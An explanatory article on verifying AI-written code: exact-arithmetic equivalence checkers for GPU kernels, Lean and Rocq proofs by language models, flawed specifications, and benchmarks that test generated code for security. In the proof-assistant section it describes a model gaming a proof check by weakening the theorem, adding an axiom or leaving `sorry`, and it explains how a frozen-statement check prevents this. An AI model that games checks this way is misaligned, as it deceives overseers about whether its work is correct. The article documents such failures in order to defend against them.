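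Many of these operations use softmax, which contains *e*ˣ, and remainders have no natural equivalent of *e*. Mirage replaces *e* with a whole number, but the replacement must still satisfy the rule *e*ˣ × *e*ʸ = *e*ˣ⁺ʸ. Suppose Mirage worked modulo 7 and replaced *e* with 2. For *x* = *y* = 4, the left side is 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 4. On the right side, the exponent *x* + *y* = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, which gives 2¹ = 2, so the rule fails.

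The powers of 2 modulo 7 repeat every three steps (2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1), so the exponent should be reduced modulo 3. For example, reducing the exponent in 2⁸ gives 2², which is 4, the same as 2⁸ modulo 7. Mirage therefore keeps two remainders for each number, one modulo a prime *p* for use outside exponents and one modulo a second prime *q* for use inside them, where *q* divides *p* − 1. After an exponential, only the remainder modulo *p* is available, so a program may apply at most one exponential on any path from input to output.

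Equivalent programs always pass this test, but exponentials weaken the guarantee for wrong ones. Li and Wu (2025), in *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates*, proved that a wrong sum of *k* exponential terms passes one test with probability at most about

*q*^(−1/(*k* − 1)),

plus a part that shrinks as *q* grows. For two terms this is 1/*q*. For 1,000 terms and a *q* of about two billion, it is 98%, so several hundred tests are needed to bring the limit below one in a million. The number of terms usually grows with the length of the input. Li and Wu also state an unproved conjecture about sparse polynomials, which have few terms for their degree, in arithmetic modulo a prime. If it is true, the test catches wrong formulas with high probability.

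Mirage's implementation uses *p* = 227 and *q* = 113, and runs one test per candidate. With such small primes, the theorem that Wu and colleagues rely on covers at most three exponential terms, so in practice the test filters candidates without the theorem's guarantee. The test compares every element of the output, which helps, and they observed no false accepts. They planned to add a stricter check for the final program.

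Mirage also can't use this test for ReLU, because remainders have no sign. Modulo 7, for example, 5 and −2 are the same. The test runs on Mirage's description of a program before Mirage turns it into GPU code, so it would not reveal a mistake in that conversion.

### Volta

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* presented Volta, a tool that checks compiled code, in November 2025. Volta reads PTX, the lowest-level language that Nvidia documents for its GPUs. CUDA and Triton both compile to PTX, so Volta can compare kernels written in either.

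One of its examples is softmax. For two numbers *a* and *b*, the simplest kernel computes the first output as

*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ).

FlashAttention first subtracts the larger of the two numbers, *M*, to avoid very large values:

*e*^(*a* − *M*) / (*e*^(*a* − *M*) + *e*^(*b* − *M*)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by *e*^*M* turns the second formula into the first. Volta does this kind of rewriting automatically for every output element.

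Volta must also deal with threads, which can run in many different orders. It runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, then the next, and records which locations each thread reads and writes. If two accesses conflict and no barrier separates them, Volta reports a race. Otherwise, every order would produce the same formulas, so checking one is enough. The researchers proved this in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

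Running the code on real hardware gives no such assurance. A well-known Nvidia tutorial presents seven increasingly fast kernels for adding up numbers, and the last three assume that the threads in a warp advance in lockstep. Volta rejected each of those three within about a millisecond and proved the other four equivalent.

Volta's guarantees apply only to kernels that the paper calls *structured CTAs*. A CTA, or thread block, is a group of threads that share fast memory. The number of threads and the array sizes must be fixed in advance, and the data must not affect which branch a thread takes or which memory address it uses. Many matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention kernels meet these conditions, but a kernel that sorts numbers does not, because it compares them to decide what to do next.

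Within this class, the proofs cover outputs that combine addition, multiplication and exponentials of polynomials. For these, Volta is sound over the real numbers. It is also *complete*, meaning that if it finds two formulas unequal, some real input makes the results differ. Both properties rest on a theorem about sums of the form

*p*₁*e*^*h*₁ + *p*₂*e*^*h*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*e*^*h*ₘ,

where every *p* and *h* is a polynomial. After merging terms whose exponents differ only by a constant, the sum is zero everywhere only if every *p* is zero. Volta can therefore collect terms and look at their coefficients, much as in the example with *x* and *y*. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, returned "unknown" on the three FlashAttention kernels that Volta compared with a plain version of attention.

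Volta checked each kernel in its evaluation in less than three minutes. It verified the convolution kernel that a language model wrote for Stanford researchers in 46 seconds, and flagged the reads outside shared memory described earlier. It took 42 to 53 seconds to check each of three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

But in these tests Volta compared only the first thread block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. It would therefore miss a mistake in how the last block handles leftover rows. Ordinary tests often miss such boundary faults too.

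### How RACER checks a whole kernel

RACER, released in October 2026, also reads PTX, but it runs every thread of every block and can follow several kernels launched in sequence. The user supplies the kernel, a reference implementation, the array sizes and the launch configuration, which sets the number of threads and how they are grouped. RACER returns one of three verdicts:

- *Equivalent*, if it proves every pair of output formulas equal.
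- *Inequivalent*, with an input on which the outputs differ.
- *Unknown*, if it can neither prove nor disprove that some pair is equal.

An old bug in vLLM shows how the second verdict arises. The kernel encodes the position of a word by rotating pairs of numbers. For a list *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, one type of model needs *x*₀ paired with *x*₁, but the kernel paired it with *x*₂:

```
reference:   c·x₀ − s·x₁
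kernel:      c·x₀ − s·x₂
difference:  s·(x₁ − x₂)
```

Setting *s* and *x*₁ to 1 and *x*₂ to 0 gives a difference of 1, so RACER returns these values with its verdict.

RACER also uses variables for memory that a kernel reads before setting it, so any leftover content that affects the result appears in the formula. It tracks the address of every write, so it detects writes outside the output array.

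Proving each output element separately would take too long. Many elements have the same formula with different variables, as when a kernel applies softmax to each row of a matrix. RACER proves one pair of formulas equivalent, then checks whether renaming the variables turns that pair into exactly the next one. If it does, the proof carries over. Vu and Tan call this *shape reduction*. For one attention kernel with 2,048 output elements, RACER needed 16 separate proofs, and the total time fell from 205 to 17 seconds.

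Like Volta, RACER runs each thread until it reaches a barrier and checks for conflicting memory accesses between barriers. It stops if it can't determine the order of two operations that affect each other. When several threads add to a shared total, RACER combines the additions at the end, since their order doesn't matter in exact arithmetic. Order can matter in floating-point arithmetic, so the same kernel might return slightly different results on each run.

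The algebra software often fails to simplify a difference to zero or to a plain non-zero number. RACER then has several ways to avoid an Unknown verdict:

1. While running the code, it recognises some long instruction sequences as familiar functions. A compiled logarithm, for example, consists of many bit operations and multiplications, which RACER replaces with log(*x*).
2. If a comparison remains unresolved, it substitutes specific numbers into both formulas. It uses exact fractions where possible and otherwise calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits. A definite difference proves the kernels inequivalent, while finding none proves nothing.
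3. It then asks Z3 for an input that separates the formulas. This helps with bugs that affect a single value, such as `x >= 0.5` in place of `x > 0.5`.

### What RACER found

Vu and Tan found the 82 bugs discussed earlier by applying RACER to 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. The bugs were in 23 libraries, and 76 were previously unknown. By the time of the paper, others had confirmed 41 of the new bugs. Developers had fixed 29 and acknowledged 4, and independent contributors had validated the other 8.

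Other methods could find fewer of the 82:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Ideal differential testing on every possible input | 47 |
| Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer | 18 |
| Volta | 9 |

The comparison favours RACER because it leaves out any bugs that another method could find but RACER could not. Volta scored low mostly because it can't process some of the code. It stopped at unsupported instructions in 41 cases.

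RACER detected 35 of the bugs through its checks for races and memory errors, and another 41 by comparing formulas. Cancellation alone exposed one of these 41, leaving a constant where there should have been zero. Substituting numbers exposed 36, and Z3 exposed the other four. Vu and Tan found the last six bugs by reading the code of kernels with Unknown verdicts.

Each kernel ran in one or more configurations, with these results:

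| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time in every attempt that could have decided | 14 | 0.6% |
| RACER refused to run the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |

Only 23 kernels, or about 1%, received an Unknown verdict in any configuration, and the table includes them among the possible bugs. The tool refuses many more kernels, mostly because they use unsupported integer operations, have branches or addresses that depend on the data, or coordinate threads in unusual ways. An engineer would have to check the refused kernels by other means.

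The 197 possible bugs don't directly give a rate of false alarms, because one bug can affect several kernels, and Vu and Tan left out duplicates and any new findings they had not reported to the developers.

On a sample of 40 equivalent kernels, a check took 6.0 seconds on average, compared with 14.5 seconds without shape reduction. Making one dimension of the arrays four times as large raised the average for 38 of these kernels to 30 seconds, almost all of it spent running the code symbolically. That is slow for a search with thousands of candidates but fast enough for the few that remain at the end. The arrays were modest in size, however. The largest version of the attention kernel above had 8,192 output elements, while a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million.

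### What exact arithmetic leaves out

Volta and RACER treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. This removes the need for a tolerance, so even the FlagGems variance error, which is too small for a typical test to detect, shows up as a difference. But it also hides every problem caused by rounding.

A checker that uses exact arithmetic can accept a code change that gives wrong results in fp32. For example, a kernel can compute variance by averaging the squared distances from the mean, or by averaging the squares and subtracting the square of the mean, which saves a pass over the data. The two formulas are algebraically identical, so the checker accepts either as a replacement for the other. The variance of 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 is 2/3, but the second method returns 0 in fp32. At that precision, numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so the average of the squares and the square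 of the mean both round to 100,020,000.

An equivalence proof can also miss changes in number format. Volta treats a conversion between floating-point formats as if it had no effect, so it would accept a kernel that keeps a long running total in 16 bits. Such kernels can be faster, so a search that rewards speed may favor them. Evaluators therefore still need to test numerical precision after equivalence has been proved.

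Overflow is a related problem. The largest number that fp32 can store is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and *e*ˣ exceeds it once *x* is above about 88.7. With an input of 100, the simple softmax kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while FlashAttention's version works normally. Volta correctly classifies the formulas as equal, but a language model that replaced FlashAttention's version with the simple one would introduce a serious bug.

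A verdict from RACER also holds only for the array sizes and launch configuration that the user declared. The softmax kernel with the wrong padding, described earlier, is correct for rows of 256 elements but wrong for rows of three, so a proof for 256 would be valid but wouldn't reveal the error. The user can add checks for awkward sizes, but a finite number of them can't cover every size the kernel might receive.

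Finally, an equivalence check cannot detect a mistake that the kernel and the reference share. Vu and Tan compared some kernels with independent implementations and others with simple versions that a language-model agent had drafted under their direction. They also compared some kernels with themselves under different settings that should not affect the result. This can reveal an error that depends on the settings, but a kernel that computes the same wrong formula under all of them will pass.

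## Proofs written by language models and checked by a proof assistant

Volta and RACER are complex programs, and a bug in either could make it accept a wrong kernel. A *proof assistant* reduces this risk by separating finding a proof from checking it. Someone states a theorem, for example that two programs return the same output for every input, and writes a proof in a formal language. A small checker then confirms that every step follows from the definitions, the permitted axioms or earlier steps. Finding a proof can take hours of trial and error, but checking it is mechanical. An untrusted language model can therefore write the proof, because the checker will reject it if it is faulty.

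### A theorem about ReLU

A program can replace negative numbers with zero, as ReLU does, by using a branch or by computing (*x* + |*x*|)/2. In Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, the two versions and the theorem that they agree look like this:

```
Definition relu (x : Z) := if x <? 0 then 0 else x.
Definition relu_fast (x : Z) := (x + Z.abs x) / 2.
```

Theorem same : forall x : Z, relu x = relu_fast x.
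```

`Z` stands for the integers. In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), a language model proved this theorem by considering two cases. If *x* is negative, |*x*| is −*x*, so the sum and half of it are both 0. Otherwise |*x*| is *x*, so the sum is 2*x* and half of it is *x*. Each step uses a rule from Rocq's library, and Rocq confirms that the rule applies. The model then extended the result to arrays with any number of dimensions by *induction*. It proved the claim for single numbers, and then that if the claim holds for arrays with *n* dimensions, it also holds for arrays with *n* + 1.

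Suppose the model had misplaced the brackets and written *x* + |*x*|/2. For *x* = 2 this gives 3 instead of 2, so the theorem would be false and Rocq would reject any attempted proof.

A model that can edit the whole file can pass the check without proving the original theorem. It can replace the theorem with an easier one, add the desired result as an axiom, or leave a gap in the proof. In Lean, another proof assistant, the word `sorry` marks a missing proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's proving system EasyProver prevents this. The system freezes the file up to and including the theorem statement, so the model can change only the proof. A separate tool then accepts the file only if it compiles without `sorry` and uses only approved axioms.

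### How LARK verifies a GPU kernel

The ReLU theorem compares two formulas, but a proof about a real GPU kernel has to account for hundreds of instructions, many threads and several kinds of memory. *LARK* describes a system, released in November 2026, in which agents write such proofs in Lean. Each proof shows that a kernel gives the same result as a PyTorch program.

Its main example is a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines of PTX, written by a language model. Each warp computes one tile of the result in a loop:

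```
repeat 16 times:
    copy the next slabs of A and B into shared memory
    barrier
    multiply the slabs and add the product to a running total
    barrier          <- missing in the faulty version
```

Without the last barrier, one thread may overwrite a slab that another thread is still reading. The faulty kernel can pass every test, because on a given GPU the warp may happen to finish reading before any thread starts to write, even though PTX does not guarantee that order.

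**The GPU model.** Before LARK receives any kernel, its developers define a simplified GPU in Lean, including the contents of every register and memory and the effect of each instruction on them. They test each instruction's definition against a real GPU on random inputs. These tests exposed one mistake, an exponential instruction defined as *e*ˣ when the chip computes 2ˣ. The PyTorch program also needs a Lean version. Agents help write it, and LARK tests it against PyTorch on random inputs.

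**Translation.** A conventional program, not a language model, converts the kernel's text into Lean data. It then converts the data back into text and compares that text with the original byte for byte. If the kernel contains an instruction outside LARK's list, the program rejects it before any proof begins.

**Race freedom.** Like Volta, LARK runs the threads in its model one after another between barriers, which is safe only if the kernel has no races. A phase is the stretch between two barriers. Let *W*(*u*) be the locations that thread *u* writes in a phase and *R*(*u*) those it reads. For every phase and every two different threads *u* and *v*, LARK must prove that

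*W*(*u*) ∩ *W*(*v*) = ∅ and *W*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

The translator generates most of these proofs, and an agent attempts the rest. The faulty kernel reads the old slab and copies the new one in the same phase, so *W*(*u*) and *R*(*v*) overlap. LARK reports two threads and the memory cell they collide on, which shows the programmer where to put the barrier.

The translated kernel is a long list of instructions and jumps, which is hard to reason about, so an agent rewrites it as nested loops. This step is called segmentation. In the matrix multiplication, for example, twelve instructions become one block that runs four times. The agent could make a mistake, so LARK also requires a Lean proof that the rewritten version always ends in the same state as the original.

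**Equivalence with PyTorch.** Agents then prove what each segment computes, using induction for the loops. After *j* passes of the main loop, the running total is the product of the first 16*j* columns of *A* and the first 16*j* rows of *B*. If this holds after *j* passes, it holds after one more, because that pass adds the product of the next 16 columns and rows. In this task *A* has 256 columns, so after 16 passes the total is the complete product.

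When Lean rejects a proof, the agent receives the error message and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, another agent judges whether the proof is merely hard, the segments are badly chosen or the kernel is wrong. A bad judgement can waste effort or end a run too early, but it cannot make LARK accept a wrong kernel.

### Results and cost

The developers tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark with twelve single operations in Level 1 and five combined operations, such as attention, in Level 2. Every model had to verify the same kernels.

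| Model that wrote the proofs | Level 1, PTX | Level 1, CUDA | Level 1, HIP | Level 2, PTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 5 of 5 |

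The failures on PTX and CUDA were false rejects, in which the model ran out of attempts or money before proving a true theorem. No model could verify the batched matrix multiplication or the depthwise convolution in either language, and all of them got stuck at the same point in the proof.

Proofs take a lot of money and computing time. On the PTX and CUDA tasks in Level 1, GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per verified kernel, including failed attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $39 but verified only the three easiest operations. Opus 5.5 processed an average of 107 million input tokens per Level 2 kernel, mostly because each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. Lean's checks during the proof search took 18 to 60 minutes per kernel with the smaller models and 6 to 8 minutes with Opus 5.5, not counting the models' own running time. RACER took about six seconds per kernel. An engineer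 would therefore use LARK on the few final candidates from a search rather than on every candidate.

LARK can verify fast, complex code. The verified PTX kernels ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the best library version, where one existed. But LARK doesn't support some of the newest Nvidia instructions, and the vendor's batched matrix multiplication, which uses them, was faster than the verified kernel.

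The developers also made 42 faulty kernels, each by changing one detail of a verified kernel, and LARK rejected them all. Because LARK would also reject many correct kernels, the reasons for the rejections are more informative than the count. LARK found a race in 10 cases, and in 18 the agent that analyses failures showed that the kernel computed the wrong function.

In the final test, LARK verified nine of ten kernels from libraries such as vLLM and SGLang. It rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from llm.c, because of the race described earlier, in which the program discards the value it reads. After a one-line change to skip the unnecessary read, LARK verified that kernel too.

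The developers rewrote each of the ten kernels into a form that LARK accepts, so none was exactly the code that its library ships. For eight of the nine verified kernels, the rewriting also changed what the code does. They replaced 64-bit indexes with 32-bit ones in several kernels, and removed the step that unpacks 4-bit weights from another. A mistake in the removed code would not affect the proof.

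### LARK's trust boundary

The *trust boundary* is the set of assumptions behind a proof that the proof checker does not itself verify. LARK's main assumptions are:

- The GPU model and the instruction definitions match the real chip.
- The Lean version of the PyTorch program is right.
- The task's description of the inputs, outputs and launch configuration is right.
- The program that turns the translated kernel back into text has no bug that hides a translation error.
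- Threads without races reach the same result in any order. This is an established theorem, but the developers did not prove it in Lean.
- Lean's own checker and its standard axioms are sound.

None of these depends on how a particular kernel works, so experts can review them once, before a search begins. After that, the amount of code they have to trust stays the same however many kernels a model proposes.

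The theorem also doesn't rule out kernel failures caused by rounding errors or overflow, because LARK, like Volta and RACER, uses exact arithmetic. Engineers still have to test for these.

Memory in the formal model is unbounded, and the theorem covers only the region reserved for the output. LARK could therefore verify a kernel that writes the correct output but also writes past the end of the array, an error that RACER's memory checks are designed to catch. A certificate also covers only the array sizes that the task specifies.

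### ProofWright and contracts for CUDA code

Chatterjee and colleagues' ProofWright checks that memory accesses stay within bounds. An agent adds a *contract* to the CUDA code, which states what must be true before the kernel runs and what will be true afterwards. VerCors, a conventional verification tool, then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

VerCors uses *permissions* to rule out races. The permissions for each memory location add up to at most 1. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any fraction of that to read it. If a contract lets two threads write to the same location in the same phase, their permissions add up to 2 and the proof fails. Threads can exchange permissions at a barrier.

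Chatterjee and colleagues ran ProofWright on 100 KernelBench kernels written by Claude Sonnet 4. It proved 74 of them free of races and invalid memory accesses, and proved that 14 of those also compute the right function. These 14 were simple operations such as ReLU, in which each thread computes one output. ProofWright took about three minutes per kernel on average. The models are from 2025, so newer ones might verify more kernels, but some of the failures came from VerCors, which relies on an SMT solver that can fail on correct code after a trivial change. In one case, VerCors could not verify a correct loop that added several products at a time, but succeeded when the researchers removed two of the products.

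Proving that a kernel computes the right function requires a contract that states the function. A language model writes this contract from the Rocq definition, and people check it by hand. The paper's ReLU example shows how an error can get through. The printed contract and kernel both use *x* + |*x*|/2 instead of (*x* + |*x*|)/2, so the kernel satisfies its contract but returns 3 for an input of 2, when it should return 2. This may be only a misprint, but VerCors cannot detect an error that the code and its contract share.

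### Software without a reference implementation

A PyTorch program serves as a ready-made specification for a GPU kernel. Most other software has no such specification, so someone must write one in logic. The benchmark *AlgoVeri* (2026) therefore treats a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof. In Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust code), the author adds contracts and hints to the program, and an SMT solver works out most of the proof. In Lean, the author guides the proof with explicit commands.

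This Dafny program is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line the postcondition. Dafny accepts the program, because 0 is indeed at least 0, but for the list [5, 3, 7] it returns 0 instead of 7. A better specification would state that the result is in the list and that no element is larger:

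```
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
```

With these two lines, Dafny rejects the program.

### How well models prove a given specification

Models have quickly become better at writing programs with proofs when they are given the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this task and reports that they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

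EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model, has proved or disproved the theorem in each of the 189 tasks of the Lean benchmark VERINA and the 77 Lean tasks of AlgoVeri. The model is given both the program and its specification and only has to write the proof. A disproof shows that the program does not satisfy the specification, so at least one of them is wrong. Ganguly and colleagues also list results for a system from the company Harmonic, which proved 160 of the VERINA theorems and disproved 23, so about 12% of the benchmark's theorems were false as written.

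Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test from programming-contest problems. Agents wrote solutions in Rust, and a tool translated them into Lean. The proofs had to cover details that mathematical functions leave out, such as whether a 32-bit number can overflow. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of statements about special cases, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts. It disproved no statements, and some of those left unproved may be false.

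### When the specification is wrong

Models do much worse when they must also write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, VCG, on 687 contest problems stated in ordinary language. With Claude Opus 4.7, 7.8% of attempts produced a program, a proof and a specification that passed every check. The best previously published result on these problems was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5.

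A verifier's acceptance rate can hide this problem. Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool converts to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny checked properties such as whether every loop ends, but not whether the result was right. The examples in the prompt had no postconditions either, so the model was following its instructions. About 93% of the programs passed the benchmark's tests, so most were correct, but Dafny's acceptance was weak evidence of that.

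VCG requires a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification, but 229 of 1,545 fully verified programs for the contest problems (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. These failures could be due to weak specifications, errors in the tests, or errors in the translation to Rust. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures each caused. Of the 1,316 programs that passed, only 535 had specifications that also passed a separate check. The other 59% gave the right answers, but the theorems proved about them were not quite what the user needed.

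Mistakes in specifications can be subtle. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models write specifications, includes a problem where the task is to find pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. In another problem, the task was to find the best rectangle, but the model's specification accepted any valid one.

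Human experts also make mistakes in specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) recounts a study of three formally verified distributed systems. The researchers inserted a bug that stopped one system from filtering out duplicate requests, and the altered code still passed verification. Another project found ten specification errors in six verified Dafny systems, and each error would have allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

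Engineers can check for several of these faults automatically. One is a precondition that no input satisfies. For example, every program fulfils a contract that covers only lists of negative length, because no such list exists. *KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes contracts for Rust code, detects this fault by adding an impossible postcondition and running the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, no input satisfies the precondition.

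An engineer can find postconditions that are too weak by looking for two programs that both satisfy the specification but give different outputs for the same input. If only one of the outputs can be right, the specification is missing a requirement. In a similar, separate check of VCG's specifications, Vempaty and colleagues turned postconditions into small programs and ran them on known right and wrong answers. Given the list [5, 3, 7] and the wrong answer 0, this check would show that the faulty `Max` contract accepts that answer. Like any test suite, the check misses errors that its examples don't cover.

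## Why passing functional tests does not establish security

A program can do everything its users ask and still let a stranger read their data. Functional tests check that intended inputs give the right results, but security requires that no input causes harm, including inputs an attacker picks after studying the code.

Rare bugs matter more for security than for everyday use. Suppose a function misbehaves on only one of the 2³² possible values of a 32-bit number. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of finding the bug. Ordinary users would almost never run into it, but an attacker who has worked out the value can send it every time.

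### Two lookups that pass the same tests

Both of these Python functions look up a user's number in a database:

```python
def find_joined(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def find_param(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()

for find in (find_joined, find_param):
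    assert find(db, "Alice") == [(1,)]
    assert find(db, "Bob") == [(2,)]
    assert find(db, "Carol") == []
```

If Alice and Bob are in the database and Carol is not, both functions pass all three tests. But `find_joined` builds its command by joining pieces of text, so nothing separates the programmer's words from the user's. If the name is O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and "Brien" as part of the command. That input causes an error, but an attacker can write input that makes the command return other people's records. Engineers call this weakness SQL injection, after the language the command is written in. `find_param` sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as data whatever characters it contains.

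A functional test that used the name O'Brien would have exposed this bug. But a programmer could make the error disappear by rejecting every name with an apostrophe, which would prevent anyone named O'Brien from using the site.

### Harm that the output does not show

Some weaknesses leave every output correct. This function compares a password or access token with the stored one:

```python
def same(a, b):
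    if len(a) != len(b):
        return False
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        if x != y:
            return False
    return True
```

A string comparison function that stops at the first character that differs returns the right answer for every pair of strings. But when it compares a guess with a secret, it runs slightly longer if more of the leading characters are right, so its running time reveals something about the secret. Python's `hmac.compare_digest` is designed to avoid this. The two functions return the same results, so neither differential testing nor a proof of functional equivalence would distinguish them. An evaluator would have to measure running times, or analyse whether the secret affects which branch the program takes or which memory address it reads. The address can affect running time because a processor reads recently used data faster.

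Tests that compare return values also miss other kinds of harm. A program may read past the end of an array and still return the right result, as the convolution kernel described earlier does on current GPUs. A login function may accept the right password and also write it to a log file that many employees can read. Evaluators therefore need separate security checks, such as the 128-bit requirement that Google set for its encryption kernels.

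### Scoring the same code twice

Several benchmarks now test each program for both function and security. BaxBench asks models to write the server side of web applications. According to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), BaxBench has 392 tasks, made up of 28 applications, each in 14 combinations of language and framework. The evaluator runs functional tests and then attacks the running application. A program counts as correct and secure only if it passes the tests and every attack fails. Another benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks in existing Python projects, based on past changes in which developers fixed a vulnerability.

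Wu, Ge and colleagues published a larger successor, LSCBench, in October 2026 (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*). They collected 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, removed the vulnerable code from each project, and asked agents to write it again from a description that never mentions security. Each vulnerability yields three tasks, in which the agent writes a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. Hidden tests then check whether the new code works and whether the original attack succeeds against it.

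The researchers also checked the tests themselves by requiring the vulnerable code to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code to pass both. Many of the original security tests searched the source text instead of running the program, so code could pass by containing certain comments. To prevent this in the new tests, the researchers pasted the lines of the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the tests to reject the result.

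Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. Wu and colleagues then ran four of the models again with one added sentence that asked for secure code:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
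| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

Without the reminder, 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were vulnerable, so a user who accepted code because it passed its functional tests would usually have accepted a vulnerability too. The reminder helped three of the four models a great deal with almost no loss of function, but most tasks still had no secure solution.

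These rates don't apply to code in general, because the researchers chose places where programmers had already made a security mistake. For most of the benchmark, they also favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. Newer models may also do better. The gap between the two scores is still informative because both come from the same programs.

### Which weaknesses models avoid

The models did best where the defence is part of writing careful code and worst where it depends on a policy that the description doesn't state:

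| Weakness | What a secure program does | Working and secure, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stays within its arrays and avoids memory it has released | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keeps file access inside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Keeps user input separate from commands | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Reads only plain data from an uploaded file | 19.0% |
| Access control | Checks whether this user may do this | 18.3% |
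| Input validation | Rejects values outside the permitted range | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuses to fetch addresses that outsiders should not reach | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leaves private data out of its responses | 0.7% |

The last two rows cover only 15 vulnerabilities between them. A model also can't always know which data a company regards as private, so part of the failure comes from the specification. But the general reminder to write secure code hardly helped with these two weaknesses, which suggests engineers should state such policies explicitly.

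One of the deserialization tasks was to rebuild a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The model had used the YAML library's default reader, which can create program objects named in an uploaded file as well as plain data. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe reader, which gives the same result on an ordinary archive, and their code passed every test.

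The models wrote working and secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in one function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function may lead a model to reproduce the original, vulnerable version. If so, small edits to existing code deserve as much scrutiny as new programs.

### The usual check for a security patch

Engineers who know about a vulnerability usually have a *proof of concept*, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. *PatchIsland* (2026), which presents a system for repairing vulnerabilities, describes the usual way to check a patch: compile the patched program, replay the proof of concept, and run the project's existing tests. Researchers call a passing patch "plausible" because it may still be wrong.

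Replaying the crashing input and running the existing tests is a weak check on a patch. The replay shows only that one input no longer causes a crash, and a patch can achieve that by removing the feature that crashed. The existing tests detect the removal only if they cover the feature. A patch can also block one route to the faulty code and leave another open.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi et al., 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function returns a list of numbers or letters between two limits. The old code checked whether both limits were text by adding their type codes. Text has the code 6, so it checked for a sum of 12, but the codes 5 and 7 also add up to 12. As a result, PHP treated a number as text and crashed on `range(9.9, '0')`.

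| | Developers' fix | Generated patch |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Checks each limit separately | Reports an error unless both limits are text |
| Crash | Gone | Gone |
| Existing tests | Pass | Pass |
| Result of `range(9.9, '0')` | 9.9, 8.9 and so on down to 0.9 | An error |

The generated patch removed PHP's documented support for mixing numbers and text. The developers had added a test of the correct result along with their fix, which exposed the mistake.

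### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. The systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted and supplied patches for 11.

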